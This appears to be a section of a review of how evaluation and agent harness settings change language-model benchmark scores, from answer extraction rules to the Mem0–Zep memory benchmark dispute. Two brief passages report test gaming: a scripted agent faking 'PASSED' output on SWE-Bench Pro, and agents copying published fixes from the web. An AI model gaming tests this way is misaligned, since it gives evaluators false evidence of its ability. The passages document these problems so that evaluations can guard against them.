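The two methods can also give very different results. In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma 4 scored 45.7% on RedSage-Bench with generated answers and 86.6% with likelihoods. Qwen3.6 went the other way, from 85.9% to 59.2%, so neither method always gives higher scores. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) rewrote question-answer pairs as plain statements and had 95 models rank them by likelihood. Across ten datasets, the results differed systematically from the models'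 answers to prompts, and the researchers conclude that the two methods measure different aspects of a model.

Some of these gaps come from applying a method wrongly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one Qwen model on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. That method read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, but the model didn't reliably begin its reply with a letter when given a chat-formatted prompt. The same mismatch lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral 7B's by only 1.6.

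### One set of questions, 26 configurations

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, measured how much choices in the evaluation harness matter when everything else is fixed. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered the same 3,679 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA). The models always gave their most probable reply, so there was no random sampling.

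Parupudi scored every model under 26 configurations, of which 24 used generated answers and two used likelihoods. The 24 combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options. Three formats labelled the options with letters followed by full stops, letters in parentheses, or digits, and the fourth added an instruction to read carefully. None of the 26 configurations was designed to make the models fail, and each resembles a setup used in published evaluations.

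Gemma 4 31B scored 88.0% in the reference configuration, which used plain letters, the original option order and generated answers. Across all 26 configurations, its score ranged from 30.6% to 88.6%. Even the steadiest models' scores varied by more than 18 points.

Four different models ranked first in at least one configuration:

| Model | Configurations won | Median lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
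| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 181.5 questions (4.9 points) |
| Qwen3 14B | 8 | 98.5 questions (2.7 points) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 question |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 3 questions |

The last two wins are down to chance, as Parupudi acknowledges, but the split between Gemma and Qwen is not. Gemma won all twelve configurations with plain or parenthesised letters, and Qwen won all six with digits. Mixtral won one likelihood configuration but ranked eleventh in the reference configuration.

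To compare the influences, Parupudi counted the questions that a model got right under every variant of one choice. The average over the models was 75.2% in the reference configuration, and it fell as follows:

| Choice varied | Variants | Questions right under every variant |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 6 | 59.8% |
| Prompt format | 4 | 39.6% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31.4% |
| All three | 26 | 10.8% |

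Scoring method caused the largest loss in accuracy, both overall and for nine of the twelve models, although it had the fewest variants. In the likelihood configurations, the prompt contained only the question and the harness scored each option as a possible continuation, so the model couldn't compare the options with one another as it could in the other 24 configurations. This made the task harder, which may account for some of the loss.

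Parupudi also compared models next to each other in the ranking on the questions that each model got either always right or always wrong. Five of the eleven pairs had identical results on those questions, and four differed on one question. Nearly all of the gaps between neighbours came from questions where the configuration changed at least one model's result. The test is strict because one unsuitable configuration out of 26 is enough to exclude a question, and it left only 72 to 336 questions per pair.

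Parupudi claims that the stable questions do not establish the order of neighbouring models, and that the top model depends on a configuration that developers rarely report. Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally capable, that multiple-choice benchmarks contain no information about ability, or that the effects would be as large for the leading proprietary models. Nor does Parupudi claim that there are always four winners, as the number drops to three without TruthfulQA. The study did not cover open-ended answers, code or agents, whose tools and context management add further choices.

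The order of worked examples in the prompt can also affect accuracy. Verma tested Qwen3 8B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five worked examples before each question, and the model scored between 35.8% and 69.8% depending on which of five orders the examples were in. Five orders and one model are too few to show how large this effect usually is.

### Replies cut off before the answer

A harness usually limits each reply to a maximum number of tokens. It may also set a stop sequence, a string that ends the reply as soon as the model writes it. Both settings date from when models answered with a letter or a short phrase. If a model reasons first, they can cut off its reply before it gives an answer.

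Verma gave Qwen3 8B the 1,319 arithmetic word problems of the benchmark GSM8K with different token limits:

| Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A score means little when many replies are cut off at the token limit, so the share of cut-off replies is a useful warning sign. Raising the limit further adds little output because most replies end on their own. In a related run, quadrupling the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens lengthened the average reply by about 1% and did not improve accuracy.

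The largest inference error in the cybersecurity audit came from a stop sequence. RedSage-Bench ended every reply at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 wrote a line break in its reasoning before giving an answer, so all its replies were empty and it scored 0.0%. After Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed more tokens and deleted the reasoning before grading, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9%.

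Another benchmark, SecEval, allowed five tokens per reply, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The program then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

Two teams can also run the same model differently without knowing it. The paper for the benchmark CyberMetric specifies random sampling at a set temperature, but its released program doesn't set a temperature. Berriche and colleagues found that using the documented settings raised one model's score from 17.2% to 57.2%, mostly because the model followed the required answer format more often. Verma cites a study in which five inference engines, the programs that run a model, produced GSM8K scores that differed by up to 16.6 points with the same weights and prompts.

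### Finding the answer in the reply

The harness still has to extract an answer from a complete reply before scoring it. Verma scored the same stored GSM8K replies with three extraction rules. Accuracy was 90.4% when the rule took the last number in the reply, 87.9% when it took the number after a required marker, and 54.6% when it searched for phrases such as "answer is". The phrase search often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

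When a rule finds no answer, the harness needs a fallback. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, examined the released marking code of eight benchmarks for models that take images as well as text. The fallbacks differed widely:

| Fallback when the program finds no option | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Choose the option whose text most resembles the reply | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA |
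| Choose an option at random | MMMU, ScienceQA |
| Assume "yes" | POPE |
| Ask a language model to extract the answer, then choose the most similar option | MathVista |
| Mark the reply wrong | MathVision |

The main example is from MMAD, a benchmark for industrial inspection. The question is whether a part is defective, the options are "Yes" and "No", and the correct answer is "Yes". The model replies, "The object is a nail," which doesn't answer the question, but MMAD's program marks it correct.

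The program measures similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. The reply has 21 characters. Its similarity to "Yes" is (2 × 2) / (21 + 3) = 0.17, because it contains the "e" and "s" in the right order. Its similarity to "No" is (2 × 1) / (21 + 2) = 0.09, because only the "o" matches. The program picks "Yes" despite the low score because it has no minimum similarity. A program that marks unclear replies wrong would give no credit, and one that guesses would give credit half the time. Likelihood scoring would ignore the reply and compare the probabilities the model gives the options.

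Hasan and Lwowski stored the replies of five open models to 1,670 MMAD questions, then changed only the fallback. The score of a model under MMAD's rule exceeds its score under the rule that marks unclear replies wrong by

difference = f × c

where f is the share of replies in which the program finds no option and c is the share of those that the fallback marks correct. Pixtral 12B gave no recognisable letter in 29.3% of its replies, and its score was 65.6% under MMAD's fallback but 44.4% without it. The difference of 21.2 points implies that MMAD's rule credited about 72% of the unclear replies. Llama 3.2 11B gained 22.0 points, from 52.2% to 74.1% before rounding. The other three models always answered with a clear letter, so f was zero and their scores were identical under both rules.

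Marking unclear replies wrong can also be unfair. People read 110 of these replies without knowing the correct answers and found that the model had committed to an option in only 23%. But in 17% it had stated the correct answer in words, such as "No.", and got no credit. Likelihood scoring had a different problem on OmniMedVQA, where Llama gave the letter A the highest probability for 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct for only 29% of them.

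Extraction rules can cause larger scoring errors than the fallback. ScienceQA's program accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Llama usually wrote the parentheses, and accepting both forms raised its score from 44.8% to 74.3%. PMC-VQA's program compares every reply with the options, even when the reply clearly gives a letter. This replaced Llama's correct choice with another option on 153 of 600 questions.

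The rule for extracting answers can change a model's score even when its answers are clear. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking ended every MMAD reply with a usable letter, but it repeated the list of options while reasoning. Eleven of MMAD's thirteen released programs take the last letter in the reply and two take the first. The model scored 78.4% under the last-letter rule and 68.9% under the first-letter rule.

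For text-only models, extraction usually works. *ABCD* (2026) reports that, for most models, about 98% of replies to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, matched the expected format. But failure rates can vary widely between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the extraction rule failed on 1.3% of MMLU-Pro replies from Gemma 3 27B, 47.4% of those from a small Llama 3 model and 69.9% of those from EuroLLM 1.7B. MMLU-Pro's own program picks a random letter when it finds none. At those failure rates, with ten options, guessing would add about 0.1 points to Gemma's score, 4.7 to Llama's and 7.0 to EuroLLM's.

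The effects in the multimodal audit came mainly from small models that ignored the instruction to answer with a letter. When Hasan and Lwowski changed only the fallback, they found no robust change in the ranking, and the strongest model stayed first. But changing ScienceQA's extraction rule moved Llama from last place to fourth. Even when the ranking stays the same, anyone who compares a new model with a published MMAD score needs to know which fallback produced that score.

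### Which questions count

A harness can also leave unreadable replies out of the calculation altogether. If a share v of the replies is readable, then

correct ÷ readable = (correct ÷ all) / v

On one CTI-Bench task, Gemma 4 gave two readable replies to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The released program divided by the number of readable replies and reported 100.0%, whereas dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. On AthenaBench's task of rating software vulnerabilities, nine of the ten models gave some unreadable replies, which the program left out. Giving those replies the worst possible mark lowered the nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 points.

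Excluding replies without a readable answer does little harm when nearly every reply can be scored. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states that it excluded such replies and reports that 101,977 of 102,048 replies (99.9%) could be scored, so counting the excluded replies in the denominator would change overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

A small number of missing replies could produce the running example's entire gap. Suppose systems A and B both answer 410 of 500 questions correctly. A's harness divides by 500 and reports 82%. B's harness drops 24 empty replies, divides by 476 and reports 86%. The two systems are equally accurate, and the difference comes from the denominators rather than the memory layer, the answering model or the judge.

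### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the marking

If a change of prompt lowers a score, the model may have answered worse, or it may have given the same answers in a form that the harness couldn't read. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the second explanation accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the answers both with conventional methods (likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice tests) and with a language model as judge.

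On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90.3% and the standard deviation about 0.5 points. The paper also gives the range of the judge's scores as 17 points, which must be an error, because twelve scores with a standard deviation that small can't differ by more than about 2.5 points.

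The rankings became steadier as well. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under each template and averaged the rank correlations between templates:

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional program recognises equivalent expressions, the correlation across all seven models was 0.96 with both conventional marking and the judge. A good extraction program can therefore be as stable as a judge. On NarrativeQA, a reading test, the correlation under conventional marking is inconsistently reported as 0.40 in the paper's text and 0.59 in its table, but both figures are well below the judge's 0.87.

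These results fit Parupudi's finding that the scoring method matters more than the prompt format. They also cast doubt on how much of Parupudi's format effect reflects the models' knowledge. Parupudi's harness allowed only eight tokens per reply and marked a reply wrong if it found no letter or digit, and Parupudi did not separate those cases from wrong answers. Some of Gemma's losses with digit labels may have come from replies that the harness couldn't read.

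The counter-evidence has limits. On GPQA Diamond, a correlation of 0.50 still leaves the ranking unstable, and when people marked one model's answers, only 52% of questions had the same result under all twelve templates. More importantly, the counter-evidence explains prompt sensitivity but does not remove it from published scores, so a score obtained with a rigid extraction rule still depends on the prompt.

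### Faults and defensible choices

Some of these settings are obvious mistakes to anyone who reads the replies, such as marking an error message as GPT-5.4's answer. The MMLU leaderboard also had one before the dispute over scoring rules. Users in the discussion *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* traced part of LLaMA's low score to a flaw in how EleutherAI's harness split text into tokens, and estimated that fixing it would raise the LLaMA models' scores by about 5 points on average.

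Berriche and colleagues labelled every change they made to the eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The four they called fixes corrected the line-break stop sequence, the five-token limit, CyberMetric's missing sampling settings, and a template containing the literal text "ANSWER: X", which led some models to copy the placeholder or reply with nothing. Most of the other changes filled in settings the benchmarks had left open. Of 72 settings, nine for each benchmark, the documentation left 36 undefined and contradicted the released code on another eight.

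Four of the choices had a reasonable alternative that changed the scores considerably:

| Choice in the standardised harness | Alternative | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| A language model extracts the answer | Use the benchmark's own extraction rules | 79.7 points between two of RedSage-Bench's rules |
| Unreadable replies count as wrong | Leave them out | 99.8 points |
| Only the correct attacker earns credit | Give credit for related attackers | 30.0 points on CTI-Bench |
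| Score the generated answer | Compare option likelihoods | 40.9 points |

The right choice depends on what the benchmark is for. If it tests instruction following, a reply in the wrong format deserves no credit, but Berriche and colleagues found no such aim in any of the eight benchmarks. Accuracy on readable replies is meaningful when reported with the share of replies that were readable. Without that share, Gemma's 100.0% is misleading. No similar argument decides between likelihoods and generated answers, and two careful teams could choose differently.

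The audit found 15 types of failure, including flaws in the questions and answer keys, and every benchmark had at least two. When Berriche and colleagues ran the ten models through the standardised harness, all except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places in the ranking on one or more benchmarks. Gemma 4 rose by three to seven places on every benchmark, mainly because the new harness could extract its answers. On the 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47. Resampling showed that chance in the choice of questions could not explain the large moves.

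The new rankings depend on the four choices in the table, so they are not necessarily the true ones. The old rankings are also partly reconstructions. For instance, SecBench had been released without a prompt or marking program, so Berriche and colleagues had to write both before they could run its "original" version.

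## How much the agent harness changes a model's score

The settings described so far belong to the evaluation harness, which poses the questions and marks the answers. A model that works through a task step by step also runs inside an agent harness, or scaffold, which gives it tools, manages its context and ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode are examples.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects, uses both an agent harness and an evaluation harness. The agent harness gives the model the text of an issue, then runs the model's commands and returns their output until the model stops or reaches a limit. The evaluation harness then runs hidden tests on the changed code and records a pass or a fail.

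A benchmark has to keep the agent's workspace separate from the one where it runs its tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same workspace the agent had just used. A scripted agent could replace the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" and get full credit without changing the code being tested. The new version copies the agent's changes into a clean workspace before testing them.

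A finished coding agent's score should include the effect of its harness, but someone comparing two language models needs to know how much of the difference in their scores comes from the harness.

### How tools, trimming, retries and stopping rules change outcomes

Models don't always adapt when a harness lacks a tool they would normally use. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven agent harnesses on office and software tasks, with programs scoring the results out of 100. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in a harness called Goose. In the 261 Goose runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, 68 of them to read a file. OpenCode has a file-reading tool, whereas Goose leaves models to read text files through the command line, as the other models did.

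**Context trimming.** A long run can outgrow the model's context window. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that this ended 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at hard tasks with mini-SWE-agent, an agent harness that never shortens the history. Claude Code and OpenCode, which summarise the history, lost at most one attempt this way. This put mini-SWE-agent at only a small disadvantage, because the other two harnesses also failed on eight of the 11 tasks. A harness can also trim too much. In 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Yao and colleagues found that the harness Nanobot had replaced tool results with a notice before the model saw them.

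Claude Code prompts a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, and OpenCode doesn't. On 447 SWE-bench tasks, Liu and Han found that 52 of Qwen3.8-27B's Claude Code runs included a cut-off reply, but only one of those runs ended with one. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of those failed.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The harnesses differed in how their runs ended. OpenHands submitted a wrong solution as finished in 14 of its 100 runs and used up its 40 turns in another 12. Goose and OpenCode never submitted a wrong solution, but often stopped without submitting any. These differences hardly affected the pass rates, which were 48%, 50% and 50% with one model and 38%, 46% and 46% with the other. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose,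 although the harnesses may count tokens differently.

### The argument that the harness matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the agent harness often affects the score more than the model does. They limit the claim to models of similar ability on long tasks that need many steps of tool use and error recovery. At each step, a model sees only what the harness puts in its context. If the harness drops a file or hides an error, a better model can't recover that information.

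They express the claim as a split of the variance in scores. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, then

Var(B) = Var<sub>M</sub>(average over H) + Var<sub>H</sub>(average over M) + interaction

The first term is how much the models differ when their scores are averaged over harnesses, the second is how much the harnesses differ when scores are averaged over models, and the third is the interaction between model and harness. Zhang and colleagues claim that the second and third terms together exceed the first. This comparison counts the interaction as a harness effect, although it depends just as much on the model.

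Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standardised harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models in more than one harness, shows wider gaps on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness built for software repair, and 34% in a generalist harness, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%.

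Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so they also ran a controlled experiment. Three models attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three harnesses, with at most 50 steps per task. The minimal harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness compressed the history, simplified the tools and retried failures. The full harness also made the model check its work at every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

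| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. In the formula above, the model term is 0.6, the harness term is 16.7 and the interaction term is 1.8 (in squared points), so the harness accounts for 88% of the variance. Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 7.8 between the average variance across harnesses and the average variance across models.

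Zhang and colleagues' ratio of harness variance to model variance, 7.8, depends on the models and harnesses they chose. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which kept the model variance small. They also made one harness deliberately bare, which raised the harness variance. Without that harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3. They don't claim that 7.8 is universal, but they do conclude that the harness is the limiting factor on long tasks.

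### The rerun as a yardstick

Two runs of the same agent can differ because the model may take a different path each time. Liu and Han therefore tested whether swapping the harness changes the score more than a rerun does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and reran every model in at least one harness. Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks, 445 of which could be scored.

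No harness was consistently best. On the hard tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and with the seventh model, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied. The harnesses' average scores across the models differed by at most 1.5 points, and the intervals for all three pairwise differences included zero.

The larger set limits the size of the harness effect more tightly. It compares three pairs of harnesses on each of four models, and for eight of the twelve differences the whole 90% interval lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much fixed text with every step.

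Liu and Han also counted flips, the tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the 45 hard tasks, the median share of outcomes that flipped was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a harness swap and 26% for a model swap. They then checked whether each harness had particular tasks it reliably won. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both of two runs. The same harness won both times in five of those cases and the winner changed in seven, about what chance would give.

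A single run can make chance look like a harness effect. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempted the 445 tasks, its pass rates in the three harnesses differed by at most 0.2 points. On the rerun, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### What 45 and 445 tasks can detect

Only the tasks on which two harnesses disagree help show which is better. With 45 tasks and 14% disagreement, there are about six such tasks. If all six favour the same harness, the result is barely significant (p = 0.03). If there were only five and all favoured the same harness, the result would not be significant (p = 0.06).

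For larger sets there is a simple approximation. If two runs disagree on a share d of n tasks, the smallest difference that a test detects four times in five is about

2.8 × √(d / n)

With d at 14%, this gives the following:

| Tasks, one run per harness | Difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|
| 45 | None |
| 100 | About 11 points |
| 445 | About 5 points |
| 2,700 | About 2 points |

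For 45 tasks, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 15.6 points, but the scores of two runs that disagree on 14% of tasks can't differ by more than 14 points. Liu and Han calculated that a difference of about 13 points on 45 tasks would be detected only half the time. SWE-bench Verified has too few tasks to detect a 2-point difference with one run per harness. Researchers would need about six runs per harness, assuming the disagreements are random.

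Chance could easily produce the 8-point gap that Vats and Golev measured on 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues' harness gains look real because they exceed the roughly 7 points that two runs of 100 tasks can detect at this noise level. Their gaps between models were smaller, so the six ranking reversals they count are weak evidence. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra solved task in 200 attempts.

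### Where Liu and Han did find harness effects

Two pairings of model and harness stood out, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the large task set, OpenCode scored 7.9 points below Claude Code and 9.2 below mini-SWE-agent. The cut-off replies probably explain part of this. When Liu and Han raised the limit on reply length and reran the affected tasks, OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Giving OpenCode the continuation prompt that Claude Code uses did not clearly help.

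With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode passed 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. OpenCode's lead was 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This is weaker evidence than the Qwen result because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set, and OpenCode's lead was under 2 points on the large set. Still, the two cases show that a gap between harnesses measured with one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

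### Why the studies disagree

Three other studies, including Harness-Bench, have run many models in several harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its vendor's own harness, with three trials per combination. The range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had nine models sort scattered records into folders in five harnesses.

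| Study | Models | Harnesses | Range between models, in points | Range between harnesses, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, almost tied | 3, one deliberately bare | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, small to frontier | Terminus-2 and 3 vendors' own | 45.1 | 8.7 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 public | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| Ou and colleagues | 9 | 5, four of them public | 27.2 | 1.3 |
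| Liu and Han, hard tasks | 7 | 3 public | 56 | 1.5 |

(Shi and colleagues' ranges come from a regression that adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark. The others compare average scores.)

Zhang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues reach opposite conclusions, although scores varied across harnesses by almost the same amount in both studies. One study tested three models of nearly equal ability, while the other tested models ranging from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Any ratio of model effect to harness effect therefore depends as much on which models were chosen as on agents in general.

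Harness-Bench allows a fairer test of Zhang and colleagues' claim, because seven of its ten models had average scores within 2.0 points of one another. Across those seven models, the harnesses' average scores differed by up to 4.3 points, or 1.7 without Nanobot, the weakest harness. So for these models, the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model, or more, but mainly because the models' scores were so close.

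One weak harness can create most of the range in scores. In Harness-Bench, Goose and Nanobot did very badly with Qwen3.8-27B, while the other five harnesses were only 1.5 points apart on average. A poor connection between a harness and the benchmark can have the same effect. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

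Yao and colleagues ran every combination once, and so did Ou and colleagues, except for one system that they ran three times. That system's average score changed by at most 0.4 points between runs, although its scores on single tasks changed by 5.9 points on average. Most of the harness effects that Ou and colleagues measured were about as small as that run-to-run variation. The average gaps in Harness-Bench are less affected by noise than its gaps for single models, because each average covers many runs.

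Agents with web access can look up the published fix for a benchmark task. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models did so in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded the results and cut off network access. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of them with GitHub blocked. If one harness allows browsing and another doesn't, part of the gap between their scores may come from copying.

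Zhang and colleagues' public examples combine leaderboards and reports from 2025 and early 2026, with different models, harness versions and test conditions. Dan and colleagues have since repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. The age of the harness may matter less than the other differences. Claude Opus 5 passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 in a current one.

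### Which claim holds for which tasks

In software repair with a well-developed harness, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness when the models differ clearly in ability. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, changing the model flipped twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. Dan and colleagues found that, for open-weight models, the choice of harness affected cost more than accuracy. Ou and colleagues found the same pattern on a folder-sorting task, as did Liu and Han in checks on spreadsheets and data analysis, though Liu and Han used only one model for those checks.

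A narrower form of Zhang and colleagues' claim holds for models that are nearly tied. A difference of a few points between harnesses can decide which model scores higher, so two such models can't be ranked from scores in different harnesses. Testing both in the same harness may not be enough to rank them either. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents built models to predict flight delays. The gain from a planned upgrade to a larger language model was about as big as the variation between identical runs, and the size of the gain depended on the agent.

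The harness matters most when a task needs something that one harness lacks. Shi and colleagues selected 82 very hard tasks from their 54 benchmarks and ran nine newer models on them once per harness. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in OpenAI's Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line and no image or web tools. Across all nine models, 42% of runs timed out in Terminus-2, compared with 26% in the alternative harness. On Harness-Bench's 26 tasks with images and other media, Kimi K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. These are small sets with single runs, but the 45-point gap between Kimi K3's scores is too large to dismiss as noise.

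Smaller models and specially trained ones also depend more on the harness. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76). On the 82 hard tasks, however, the strongest models gained most from their vendors' own harnesses.

The best harness can also change with the scoring rule. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode had the highest average score when tasks earned partial credit, but OpenClaw completed slightly more tasks in full. Cost can also matter when choosing between harnesses with similar accuracy. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found no detectable difference in passes between Claude Code and OpenCode, but the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

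## How mismatched scores are reported in practice

Mem0 and Zep are competing companies, each with a memory system of the same name. Since April 2025, the two companies have published LoCoMo scores for Zep ranging from 58.44% to 94.7%. The scores come from different dates and test conditions, but other developers have copied some of them into comparison tables that omit those conditions.

### The dispute over Zep's score

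Chhikara and colleagues, who developed Mem0, started the dispute with the paper that introduced it. They reported these overall scores on LoCoMo:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full-context baseline | 72.90% |
| Mem0 with graph memory | 68.44% |
| Mem0 | 66.88% |
| Zep | 65.99% |
| ChatGPT's built-in memory | 52.90% |

Chhikara and colleagues' headline claim is that Mem0 improves on ChatGPT's memory by 26%. This is a relative gain, equal to 14 percentage points. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers and describe the judge as a separate, more capable model, but don't name it.

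Zep objected in a blog post. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* lists three mistakes in how Mem0 had set up its product:

- Mem0 gave both speakers the role of the user, although the structure it chose expects one user talking to an assistant.
- It added timestamps to the text of the messages instead of using Zep's field for them, which would interfere with questions about time.
- It ran searches one after another instead of in parallel. This affects speed, not accuracy.

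Chhikara and colleagues also noticed that searches often failed just after they had loaded the conversations into Zep, while the same searches worked much better several hours later. A test that starts too early would therefore understate Zep's accuracy.

Winks's *Zep vs Mem0*, a comparison from the data-governance company Atlan, reports that Zep first claimed a score of 84% on LoCoMo. Mem0 replied that Zep had counted the benchmark's adversarial questions, which the usual test leaves out, and recalculated the score as 58.44%. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) dates this reply on GitHub to 8 May 2025. Zep then corrected its figure to 75.14%, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Zep's post no longer gives the first figure, saying only that Zep "erred in how we calculated" the score. It also states that both companies excluded the adversarial questions.

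Zep says its corrected score of 75.14% beats Mem0's best by 10%. That is again a relative gain, equal to 6.7 points. Zep measured its own score but took the scores for Mem0 and every other rival from Mem0's paper, as it notes under its chart.

The two companies' accounts can be checked with some arithmetic. The usual test has 1,540 questions, so 58.44% is 900 correct answers and 75.14% is 1,157. Suppose Zep had counted the 446 adversarial questions like any others and got every one right. Its score would then have been at most

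- (900 + 446) / 1,986 = 67.8%, starting from Mem0's figure
- (1,157 + 446) / 1,986 = 80.7%, starting from Zep's

Neither Mem0's figure nor Zep's reaches 84%. Zep could have arrived at 84% by counting its correct adversarial answers but still dividing by 1,540. That would take about 394 correct adversarial answers if Mem0's figure is right, or 137 if Zep's is. Mem0's co-founder seems to have had this error in mind, because the reply gives the right calculation as "(correct answers from Categories 1–4) ÷ (total questions from Categories 1–4)". The arithmetic assumes that all three figures describe the same set of answers, which may not be true.

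Both figures leave out the adversarial questions, so those questions can't explain the remaining gap between 58.44% and 75.14%. The gap is 257 questions, far more than the variation between runs, so it must come from the set-up, the prompts, the models or the marking. Winks points out that neither figure is independent, because each company measured its rival.

### How adversarial questions change a score

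Developers still treat the 446 adversarial questions differently. If s is a system's accuracy on the usual 1,540 questions and r is its accuracy on the adversarial ones, then including them changes the score by

(446 / 1,986) × (r − s) = 0.225 × (r − s)

The score rises if the system handles adversarial questions better than ordinary ones, and falls otherwise. Three systems show how large the effect can be:

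| System | 1,540 questions | All 1,986 questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoMem* | 48.6% | 38.3% | −10.4 |
| Hebb Mind | 73.8% | 77.0% | +3.2 |
| *Scalaris* (2026) | 90.8% | 92.6% | +1.8 |

*CoMem*'s system declined to answer only 2.5% of the adversarial questions, while Scalaris, a memory system for business assistants, got 98.7% of them right. Hebb Mind, an open memory project, publishes its results alongside those of its rivals.

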